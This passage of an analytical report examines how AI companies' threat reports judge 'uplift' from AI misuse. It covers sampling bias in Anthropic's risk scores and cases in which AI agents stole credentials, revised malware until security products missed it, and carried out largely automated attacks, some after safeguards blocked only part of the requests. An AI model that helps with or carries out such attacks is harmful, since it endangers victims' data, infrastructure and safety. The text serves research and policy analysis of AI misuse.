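This correction also weakens a common objection to the study, that its sample doesn't represent all malicious users. If medium-or-higher accounts had been five times as likely as low-risk ones to enter the sample throughout the year, both percentages would be wrong, but the 2.5-fold increase in the odds would still be right. To dispute that increase on these grounds, a critic needs a reason why the accounts' relative chances of entering the sample changed during the year.

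High-scoring accounts may have become more likely to end up in the study, relative to low-scoring ones, because Anthropic got better at recognising network intrusions, which go with high scores, or because automated blocks stopped more low-risk accounts before they left enough detail for the study. Still, a 2.5-fold change in these relative chances within months would be large. Even if they had doubled, the true share of high-scoring accounts would have risen from 33.5% to 39%. Some real increase therefore seems likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

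The problem may be worse in any follow-up study. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques that correlate with high scores. A follow-up would then find more high-scoring accounts even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

Ratings could also have risen without any change in who entered the sample. A stronger Claude model can enable more harm, so the same request from the same person may receive more vulnerability points. A more sensitive safety classifier may add impact points. Small increases could move many accounts past the cutoff for medium risk, because it lies near the middle of the scores, where many accounts probably cluster. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points is enough to raise the share above the cutoff from 33.5% to 56.1%.

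Anthropic could help separate these explanations by publishing the average threat, vulnerability and impact scores for each half of the year. If most of the rise came from vulnerability points, stronger models would be a better explanation than more dangerous people. Anthropic could also report the results separately for accounts that automated systems found and accounts that investigators found.

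### Is the number of attackers growing?

Guru and colleagues also state that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. They support this with the rise in the percentage of actors rated medium or higher, but that percentage can rise even when the number of actors falls. If 10 of 30 actors were rated medium or higher in one period and 5 of 9 in the next, the percentage would rise from 33% to 56% while the number of actors fell by 70%.

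The number of accounts in the sample isn't a good guide either, because it depends on how many cases Anthropic's staff documented well. Verizon's 793 actors over 11 months average about 72 a month. Guru and colleagues added a twelfth month and reached 832. If they kept all of Verizon's 793, the extra month added only 39 accounts, about half the earlier average. Anthropic may not have finished writing up its latest cases, so the drop is weak evidence that attackers lost interest in Claude.

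Anthropic chose this sample for its detail, so it is not evidence that more attackers are using AI than a year earlier. More attackers may well be using it, though, as more people in most other occupations are.

### Does the score measure uplift?

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The score from June contains no estimate of the harm without AI. The vulnerability part measures what the model could enable, and would be the same for someone who needed the help and someone who didn't. The impact part comes closer to measuring uplift, because investigators consider consequences "attributable to AI’s involvement". But it is worth at most 30 points, and those points also depend on the classifiers' scores.

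The score can therefore rank people in the opposite order from uplift. An expert with obvious criminal intent might score 33 for threat, 28 for vulnerability and 25 for impact, a total of 86, but gain no uplift because they would have succeeded without Claude. A novice with less obvious aims might score 12, 28 and 10, a total of 50, even though they could have done nothing alone.

Guru and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the scores that technical skill, the number of techniques and the choice of interface are all weak predictors of how much uplift a model might provide. Skill is part of the score, so they removed it before calculating the correlation, which was r = 0.28. This means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. But the rest of the score includes intent and attempts to avoid detection, which are not forms of uplift. Whether skilled people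 gain more from AI remains an open question. In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious users, the answer determined whether enforcement data understate or overstate uplift.

The way accounts entered the sample may also have weakened the correlation. Imagine a population of 1,000 attackers:

| | High risk apart from skill | Low risk apart from skill | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 100 | 100 | 50% |
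| Unskilled | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |

Here skilled attackers are four times as likely as unskilled ones to be high risk. Suppose that investigators document everyone who is skilled or high risk, but only one in seven of the 700 who are neither. The sample then has 100 people in each of the four groups. Half of the skilled people in it are high risk, and so are half of the unskilled, so skill appears to make no difference to risk.

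Anthropic's summary also reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which Anthropic attributes to AI doing technical work for its users. That would be a large access gain, but these figures count the techniques people used Claude for, not the ones they could perform as a result. Suppose an expert had already mastered all 20 techniques, and a novice only 3 of the 16. If all of Claude's code worked, the novice gained 13 techniques and the expert none. If the novice couldn't get any of it to run, neither gained any. Anthropic would have recorded 16 techniques for the novice in both cases.

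### Familiar techniques in new hands

Verizon's measure is more useful for detecting new capability. If Claude were helping people do things that almost nobody could do before, we would expect many requests to involve techniques with few known tools. Fewer than 2.5% did, which is evidence against widespread new capability among the people Anthropic caught.

The evidence has limits, some of which Verizon points out. "Rare" means uncommon within MITRE's existing catalogue, so the count could not include a completely new technique or a new way of combining old ones. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to an AI agent linking the techniques with little human direction, and MITRE's catalogue has no entry for that.

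A small share of observations can also involve a large share of people. Verizon's calculation covers 9,897 observations, or about 12 per actor, so fewer than 2.5% means at most 247 observations. If the rare techniques were scattered at random, as many as 27% of the actors could have sought help with at least one. They are probably more concentrated than that, since a person interested in one obscure technique may be interested in others, but Verizon's figure alone doesn't show how concentrated they are.

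MITRE's list is also an imperfect measure of rarity. The catalogue draws on public reports, and MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* warns that these favour new and interesting techniques over routine ones, and techniques that the reporting organisation can see. Using them to judge how common a technique is "might give deceiving answers". Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that 36% of the techniques in the catalogue did not appear in any of 22 major industry sources. Some of those may be rare, and others may be hard to observe. An exotic technique could also look common because researchers find it interesting and report it often.

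We can learn very little about access gain from a technique's rarity, since even a technique with 55 known tools may be beyond an amateur. Verizon's median would be the same whether Claude let thousands of amateurs use such a technique for the first time or saved thousands of experts an hour each. Verizon writes that AI is lowering the barrier for less sophisticated attackers, but its tool count doesn't measure by how much.

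The count can't measure efficiency gain either, because doing a familiar thing faster or more often doesn't change how rare it is. Verizon's data on break-ins offers a separate clue about results. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for which attackers sought AI help in getting into a network, but its share of those break-ins had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may improve inexperienced groups' English without making their emails succeed more often. That would be an access gain in writing, but not in breaking into companies. The comparison leaves out fraud against individuals, which Verizon's report doesn't cover.

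### Comparisons within the sample

Guru and colleagues have stronger evidence when they compare the accounts in their sample with one another, because all of those accounts had passed through the same filters. They can find that people who used Claude for lateral movement scored about 10 points higher than the rest without knowing how many attackers exist or what share of them Anthropic catches.

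Some of the study's checks are also reassuring. Removing technical skill from the score leaves the six highest-scoring actors in the same order and barely changes the ranking of the others, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two versions. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year, and it should have risen if Anthropic had written fuller summaries in the second half.

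The comparison of techniques is still partly circular. Someone who asks for help with lateral movement probably gets a higher score for the request itself, because it reveals intent and could lead to serious harm. Removing skill from the score doesn't fix this. Selection could also exaggerate the gap if Anthropic documents lateral movement mainly in severe cases and misses the clumsy attempts.

These faults are minor for a team deciding which accounts to investigate first. The study gives the team good reason to pay less attention to how many techniques a person asks about and more to whether they want help operating inside a network. It also shows that at least 54 people sought Claude's help with lateral movement, though they may not be representative.

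Those 54 accounts would be a good place to look for uplift. Investigators could check whether each person had already moved through networks without AI, whether they had tried to and failed, and whether Claude's help worked. Security companies or victims may hold records of some of these people's earlier attacks. Even a dozen well-documented histories would be better evidence of access gain than another year of risk scores.

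## How published threat reports have judged uplift

Outsiders can recalculate the scores and technique counts for Anthropic's 832 accounts, but most published judgements of uplift are a sentence or two in a threat report, based on cases that readers can't inspect. In February 2024, the first of these reports found that AI gave attackers little they didn't already have. By September 2026, Anthropic was writing that AI had closed much of the gap between a lone hacker and a state's team. Models improved a great deal in between, but what the companies looked for and how much they could see also changed.

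### OpenAI: from state hackers to romance scams

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly wanted help with research, translation and code. Microsoft reported no especially new attack techniques. OpenAI said that GPT-4 added little to what public tools without AI could already do. It based that judgement on earlier tests by outside security experts and presented the five groups' activity as consistent with it. OpenAI was therefore estimating what GPT-4 could do for an attacker rather than measuring what these groups had gained.

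By October 2025, OpenAI had concluded from its own cases that threat actors were "building AI into their existing workflows", and it found "no evidence of new tactics". Three cyber cases supported this. The Chinese-language phishing group discussed fine points of encryption but protected its traffic with one fixed key, which suggested a competent but unsophisticated developer. Some Korean-language accounts overlapped with a known campaign, but OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had produced its malware. A Russian-speaking developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

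This is good evidence about what ChatGPT supplied, but weaker evidence about what the developers built, because ordinary components can be combined into an unusual program and OpenAI couldn't verify anything that happened off its platform.

OpenAI's February 2026 report dealt mainly with scams and influence operations, and it judged them by their results. OpenAI wrote that AI-generated content on its own did not appear to be "the decisive factor" in how much attention an operation received. In one romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, fraudsters used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to pose as a dating service for Indonesian men. OpenAI thought targeted social media adverts did much to draw people in. The scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm either figure.

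AI can add a lot without being decisive on its own. Suppose the adverts bring in 500 people a day and the staff can answer only 50. A chatbot that answers all 500 could raise the number of victims tenfold, but it would add nothing without the adverts to bring people in.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote social media posts about data centres, electricity prices and tariffs. OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts. It put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI did not estimate uplift, and said it could not tell why the operators had chosen American models over Chinese ones, which might have written the comments equally well.

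OpenAI's "false front" report of October 2026 continued in this direction. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see its models write any of the campaigns' content.

### Google: from productivity to autonomy

Google's Threat Intelligence Group has changed its published view more often. In January 2025 it found that attackers were using Gemini to work more productively, not to gain new capabilities. Ten months later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers had begun deploying malware that itself uses AI.

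The evidence was a list of five malware families. Google had observed three in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. One of those two, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Gemini to rewrite its code, but its author had disabled the part that would install the new version. Google found that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device.

PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine, was the stronger case. It queried an open-weight Chinese model for short commands to collect documents and system information. Google points out that malware normally has such commands written into it. If a programmer had written these in advance, the malware would have stolen the same documents. The method was new, but APT28 may have gained very little from it, unless it made the malware harder to recognise.

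Two less prominent cases in the same report are more informative about access gain. A China-linked group used Gemini for help with cloud systems that it didn't know well. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, moved from public hacking tools to custom malware, which Google calls an evolution in the group's capability. Using Gemini may have improved the group's programming but harmed its operation, because while developing the malware, the group gave Gemini a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

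Google wrote in the February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is a much higher bar than the "novel capabilities" of January 2025. A group could do something new without changing the threat landscape, so readers can't treat the two statements as measurements of the same thing at different times.

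Google also said that in late 2025 it found more links between misuse of Gemini and real operations. One group used Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards Google saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. Without that link, Google would have known only about the searches.

Even so, each company saw only some of the misuse. Google found a tool advertised as creating autonomous agents but no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks, although three months earlier Anthropic had described an espionage campaign run largely by Claude agents.

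The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This one let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first.

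Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no prompts to read. It relied on the exploit script, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, which language models spot better than traditional scanning tools do. That makes discovery by AI more plausible, but human reviewers also find logic errors, so the case doesn't establish new capability.

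The same edition contains a rare statement about what an attacker could have done without AI. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code. Google judged that the resulting collection of attack code "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". That is plausible and would be a large efficiency gain, but Google does not estimate how many people or months the work would have taken without AI.

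SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes the main case in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (September 2026). An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign. The six-hour figure measures speed, but to estimate uplift, investigators would also need to know how long a similar theft takes without agents.

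Such comparisons may be getting harder to make. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, assumes that every threat actor now uses AI to some extent and that "their operations have benefited". If they do all use AI, no current attackers can serve as a comparison group, and evidence that they have benefited has to come from older attacks or experiments.

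By November, Google was emphasising how much of an attack AI carries out (*The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, 2026). Its full November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has a subtitle about agentic activity crossing "a significant threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Google now puts the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026).

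Autonomy differs from uplift. If a skilled hacker could have carried out the same attack in the same time, automating it frees the hacker for other work but doesn't make that attack more harmful. A noisy automated attack may even be easier to stop. The threat grows if attackers use the time they save to attack more victims. Hultquist gave this kind of explanation in a statement from Google, saying that the attacks use no "groundbreaking methods" and exploit unfixed flaws "with much greater speed and scale".

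Google's judgement of influence operations has hardly changed. It found no breakthrough in February or May 2026. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in the September edition Google found improvements in translation and fake personas but no major leap. If Google's cyber judgements had become more alarming only because its analysts had adopted a more dramatic tone, we might expect their judgements of influence operations to have changed too. This rough check can't rule out better detection as the explanation, because Google's ability to detect break-ins may have improved more than its ability to detect propaganda.

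### Anthropic: has AI closed the gap between lone hackers and states?

Anthropic's September 2026 report makes the boldest claim and explains most fully what the company means by uplift. Anthropic looks at an operation's speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale correspond to efficiency gain. Depth, which Anthropic doesn't define precisely, seems to cover how far attackers get inside a target and how much specialist knowledge they can apply there. For an attacker who lacked that knowledge, more depth would be an access gain.

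Anthropic's central claim is that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It bases this mainly on the Russian espionage group, the French-speaking hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates. It says each attacked many victims at once in a way that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It concedes that no operation depended on "some entirely novel technique".

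The claim and the concession are compatible, because Anthropic's argument is about cost. A criminal has reason to attack when

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a small company would yield $20,000 and an attack has a 10% chance of working. The expected payoff is $2,000. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour, a rational criminal leaves the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack pays, even though neither the technique nor the chance of success has changed. Anthropic similarly expects AI to make previously marginal targets worth attacking.

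#### The Russian espionage group

Anthropic calls this group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine's government or its drone industry. The hackers took over the network settings of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which let them redirect guests' traffic. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. In North Africa, they stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority. AI helped at every stage, and the hackers mostly refined the automated workflows.

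The record of what the group did with Claude is therefore unusually full. But the American government also blames Midnight Blizzard for the SolarWinds breach, which reached nine federal agencies and about 100 companies and was discovered in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT. If Anthropic's attribution is right, this group could already run large espionage campaigns against many victims without a language model. Anthropic doesn't make the natural comparison, which is with the group's own earlier work.

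The claim of uplift is most convincing on speed. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents revised the malware until the product no longer detected it. Detection used to slow attackers down, and Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI has shifted that burden to defenders.

Suppose a group's malware works for 7 days before defenders recognise it, and its programmers then need 14 days to replace it. The group has working malware a third of the time. If AI cuts the replacement time to one day, the group has working malware 7 days out of every 8, or 88% of the time, which is about 2.6 times as much, without any new kind of attack. Security companies may be able to estimate the real figures for a group from dated samples of its malware from before and after it adopted AI.

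#### The lone hacktivist

The French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, is better evidence for the claim about individuals. This one person got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included think tanks and software companies that serve political parties. The hacktivist stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including party donor and member records. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some listing people's political opinions. They combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from other breaches and built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

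The hacktivist also used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement about novel techniques, because attacking websites through undocumented flaws is an old practice.

Anthropic compares the hacktivist with a hypothetical team of skilled people, but uplift depends on the comparison with the same person working without AI. Working alone without Claude, an expert might have ended up with fewer targets and a slower search engine, while a novice might not have breached anything. Anthropic doesn't describe the hacktivist's earlier work or training. The custom scanning tool that the hacktivist built might suggest an experienced programmer, but it might also have been made with AI.

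Lone hackers could do serious damage before AI. In 2015, a hacker known as Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, published about 400 gigabytes of data from the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team. One deep intrusion by one person is therefore not enough to show uplift. Breaching 14 organisations and also building the search engine is more unusual. The number of victims is better evidence of uplift here than the sophistication of any single breach.

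Anthropic goes further, writing that the main difference between smaller criminal groups and state-sponsored organisations is now intent, not sophistication. Its own cases don't support that. The Russian group had tools for breaking into iPhones and controlled hotel guests' internet traffic, and Anthropic describes nothing comparable in the hacktivist's campaign. The two used AI agents in similar ways, but that doesn't mean they were equally capable.

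Anthropic's report gives another reason for caution about who counts as unskilled. In the group that searched security products for unknown flaws, at least two operators were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their being students is therefore weak evidence of access gain.

#### More output, little audience

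Anthropic found that influence operations made large gains in output but much smaller ones in results. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages across roughly 70 fake news sites. Most of them drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic put the operation in the second-lowest category of the Breakout Scale. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, largely because it had a radio station. The advertising agency's uplift was probably enormous in articles published but may have been close to zero in readers persuaded.

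### Why the verdicts changed

The judgements look more consistent when we separate the question of new techniques from the question of how much work AI did.

| Report | Were the attack techniques new? | What AI did in the main cyber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | None especially so | Research, translation and help with code |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No | Phishing emails and pieces of code |
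| Google, February 2026 | No "breakthrough capabilities" | Research on targets, phishing and coding |
| Google, May 2026 | A new flaw, but a familiar kind of attack | Probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | None entirely new | Ran commands and stole data from many victims |
| Google, November 2026 | No "groundbreaking methods" | Carried out several stages of an attack |

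The answers in the middle column barely change in almost three years, while those in the last column change a great deal. In 2026, a company that stresses new techniques will sound calm and one that stresses how much of the work AI did will sound alarmed, even if both have investigated the same cases. Part of the shift since 2024 is therefore a change in the criterion companies use to judge uplift.

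Part of it also comes from better models and better software around them. One ShinyHunters affiliate extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. Nothing like this appeared in the February 2024 announcement. New measures or better detection couldn't have revealed such work unless a model could do it. Several groups also used publicly available programs that coordinate AI agents, so a hacker in 2026 would have had better tools even with an older model.

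Nobody can say from the reports what share of the change each cause explains, and part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a provider investigates 100 cases in 2024 and another 100 in 2026, and that it could grade all of them by a strict test or a broad one:

| Test | Cases that pass, 2024 | Cases that pass, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: the attacker used a technique nobody had before | 1 | 2 |
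| Broad: AI made the attack faster, wider or deeper | 20 | 60 |

If the provider used the strict test in 2024 and the broad one in 2026, its published number would rise from 1 to 60. The share of this increase due to the change of test depends on whether we change the test or the cases first. If we switch to the broad test first and keep the 2024 cases, the number rises by 19, about a third of the increase, and the change in cases adds the other 40. If we switch to the 2026 cases first and keep the strict test, the number rises by 1, and the change of test adds the other 58, nearly all of the increase.

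A provider could avoid this problem by publishing all four numbers. Analysts would grade old and new cases by the same tests and, where possible, without knowing which year a case came from.

Grading the old cases again would not add the attacks that the provider never saw, so changes in detection would still be hard to separate from the other changes. Google said that its visibility had improved by February 2026, and its May edition drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini's records. Better models can also improve detection directly, because a provider sees far more when an AI agent carries out an attack than when an attacker takes code from a chatbot and runs it elsewhere. A more capable model can therefore both increase the harm and make existing harm more visible.

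### Who gains from a judgement

Companies have several reasons to publish threat reports, and these don't all favour the same conclusion about uplift. A company shows that it is vigilant by describing the groups it has banned. Stressing danger may help it sell security products or win support for regulation, while reporting little uplift reassures customers and governments that its models are safe to use.

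Google coupled its announcement about autonomous attacks with a description of Google AI Threat Defense, which it sells to protect against them. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", and the same report promotes its proposals for American AI policy. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and mentions their safeguards. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but the absence of cases could also reflect limited access, higher prices or misuse that Anthropic missed.

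OpenAI had a more direct conflict of interest in its June 2026 report. One of the networks it describes had links to accounts spreading claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI calls "entirely false". The other campaigned against data centres, which OpenAI needs. The company was therefore investigating its own critics, or people pretending to be critics. However, it plainly rated the operation's impact in the lowest category, which counts in its favour.

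Some security researchers think the companies exaggerate. After Google's November 2025 report on malware that uses AI, Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, told Ars Technica that the examples showed how slowly such threats were developing. Google described two of the five programs as experimental, which partly supports his view. But his criticism is about the quality of the malware, and it doesn't apply to the 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents stole data from real organisations. The research on commercial security reports discussed earlier supports a more general worry that firms neglect cases unlikely to interest customers.

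The companies' best reply is that they see things nobody else can. A social media platform usually discovers an influence operation after its posts are online, whereas Anthropic may see the operators choosing targets and writing drafts. Only OpenAI could have known that a Chinese user had asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. But outsiders sometimes notice an operation first. Anthropic found the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence.

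The providers' evidence is necessary because they have special access, but their judgements of uplift can still be wrong. A security company that has followed an attacking group for ten years may know more than the provider about what that group would have done without the model.

A reader can give more weight to statements that a company had reason to leave out. Google disclosed that PROMPTFLUX used Gemini, and OpenAI disclosed that the Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. Neither disclosure makes the company's safeguards look stronger. Outside confirmation also adds weight. Anthropic published internet addresses and other traces that victims can look for, and Microsoft had independently described the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026. Such checks can confirm that an attack took place and who was behind it, but not that it would have been slower or smaller without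 Claude.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The main AI transparency laws in Europe and California don't require companies to publish the attempts they block or the share of misuse they detect.

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to report what share of misuse they detect. The law is why OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of moderation decisions in Europe, and it also asks companies that moderate content automatically for indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. A company can provide these by checking the decisions its system made. To estimate a detection rate, it would also have to look for misuse the system missed, which the law doesn't specifically require.

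The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A request that a classifier blocks has no such consequences. The reports go to regulators, so researchers and the public may never see them.

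California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, and some cases in which model weights are stolen or a developer loses control of a model. The definition does not cover ordinary bans or refusals.

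Companies can therefore choose which blocked attempts to describe, and can stop publishing threat reports without breaking any of these three laws. Requiring them to publish every blocked request would add little, because most would be false alarms or too vague to interpret. Readers would learn much more from detection rates in tests with planted accounts and from the rules for choosing which cases to publish.

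## What failed attacks show

Uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. A failed attack shows only the result with AI, and what that result means depends on why the attack failed. Many of the operations that AI companies describe achieved very little, but this does not prove that AI gave the attackers little help.

### Four reasons for failure

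A criminal might use a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but never collect a ransom. Any of four things may have gone wrong.

| What went wrong | What it implies about uplift |
|---|---|
| A safeguard blocked the request that mattered | The guarded model added little at that step, but the unguarded model might have added a lot |
| The provider banned the criminal, or the police made an arrest | The model may have been helping a great deal until that day |
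| The model's help was wrong | The model added little, or did harm if the criminal lost weeks on code that never worked |
| Something unrelated to the model went wrong, such as the victim having good backups | Almost nothing, because the model's code may have been perfect |

Wrong help from the model is the only direct evidence that its abilities are limited, and even then a more skilled user might have caught the mistake. The causes of failure can also combine. A criminal whose request is blocked may guess the missing step incorrectly, and an investigator who sees only the broken code will blame the criminal's lack of skill and overlook the safeguard.

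### Uplift without success, and success without uplift

Most serious attacks succeed only if several steps all work. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an amateur's chances of completing them are 10%, 50% and 2%. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the first figure to 90%, the chance of success becomes 9 in 1,000. That is a ninefold uplift, but 99.1% of attempts still fail.

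A single failure is therefore almost equally likely with or without the model's help. Even 300 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time with the model, compared with 74% without it. An amateur who gets past the first step has also made progress that the final result doesn't show, and may find help with the other two steps later.

A misuse attempt can also succeed without showing how much AI helped. Anthropic found four people using Claude to write for Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik, and at least one of their scripts went on air. The propaganda reached an audience because the writers had access to established broadcasters, and RT would presumably have filled the same airtime without Claude. The uplift was in how much one staff member could write, and the broadcast is not evidence of how large that uplift was.

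### A rocket, some malware and an unreleased model

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

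Anthropic doesn't say why the test failed. If Claude's software was faulty, the failure is evidence that Claude's help was wrong. If a blocked request left a gap in the software, the safeguards helped cause the failure. If the motor was bad, we learn nothing about Claude from the failure. Rocket programmes without AI regularly fail tests, so the result is weak evidence against uplift.

The fact that the group had software it thought worth launching is more informative. Anthropic says that the weapons developers in its report already had the relevant hardware and experience with it, so Claude was most likely to make a difference in the software. The size of that difference depends on whether the group could have found engineers to write the same code.

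A model can also speed up a project that is still failing. Suppose a rocket works on its eleventh test, and each of the ten earlier failures takes two months to diagnose and fix by hand, or one month with a model. The rocket flies after 20 months without the model and after 10 with it. Someone who checks in the ninth month would see only failures either way. Banning the Yemeni group may not have ended the help it received, because Anthropic found evidence that the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

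OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a project that ended even earlier. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to improve malware hidden in a fake copy of a popular gaming tool. The malware could steal passwords and give the attacker remote access, abilities that OpenAI called "not particularly novel". OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the hosting company to remove the code. Some samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files, but OpenAI saw no evidence of wide distribution.

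The developer's requests to ChatGPT are better evidence of uplift than the outcome, which may only show that OpenAI acted in time or that few gamers would have downloaded the fake tool. The developer knew how Windows works internally but got stuck on routine problems, such as a web request that kept failing, and asked ChatGPT to fix them. ChatGPT seems to have made a competent programmer more efficient.

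OpenAI also notes that the developer used ChatGPT to work faster, but that this gave OpenAI the chance to find the malware. If the developer would otherwise have gone unnoticed, using ChatGPT did the operation more harm than good, even if every answer was correct.

A group of Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model but never got to use it. Their attempts show demand for the model, but not what it would have added. According to Anthropic, the group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from one theft. It then turned to the AI industry and attacked about 30 companies in four days. Criminals who put that much effort into reaching a better model presumably expect it to be useful or to sell for a high price, though they may be wrong.

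The pace of those attacks is some evidence that the group gained efficiency from the models it already had. But criminals were running automated attacks on thousands of websites long before language models existed, so we can't tell from speed alone how much AI contributed.

### Influence operations without an audience

Influence operations often fail because hardly anyone sees the posts, which has nothing to do with the model. Investigators usually grade these operations on the scale in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, which Ben Nimmo, a researcher who later joined OpenAI, devised in 2020.

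| Category | How far the operation gets |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

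Anthropic placed a Turkish company's election-manipulation service in Category Two. The company ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Its dashboards recorded millions of views, but Anthropic couldn't verify them and found no sign that the material had reached genuine communities. A man in rural Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Anthropic put him in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos had spread beyond the accounts posting them, so the rating looks too high by Brookings' definition. Like the French advertising agency, he probably increased his output a lot but gained little or no influence.

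The scale has several limits as a measure of uplift. It records how far material spreads, but SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that analysts can assess influence rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. An operation that seeks a small audience can also succeed while scoring low. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral and works less well for others. In one case Anthropic found, someone delivered testimony ghost-written with Claude at a session of the UN Human Rights Council, and reaching a few diplomats may matter more to that operation than reaching a million viewers. Read literally, the scale would also assign Category Six to a call for violence that nobody saw.

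### The November 2025 espionage campaign

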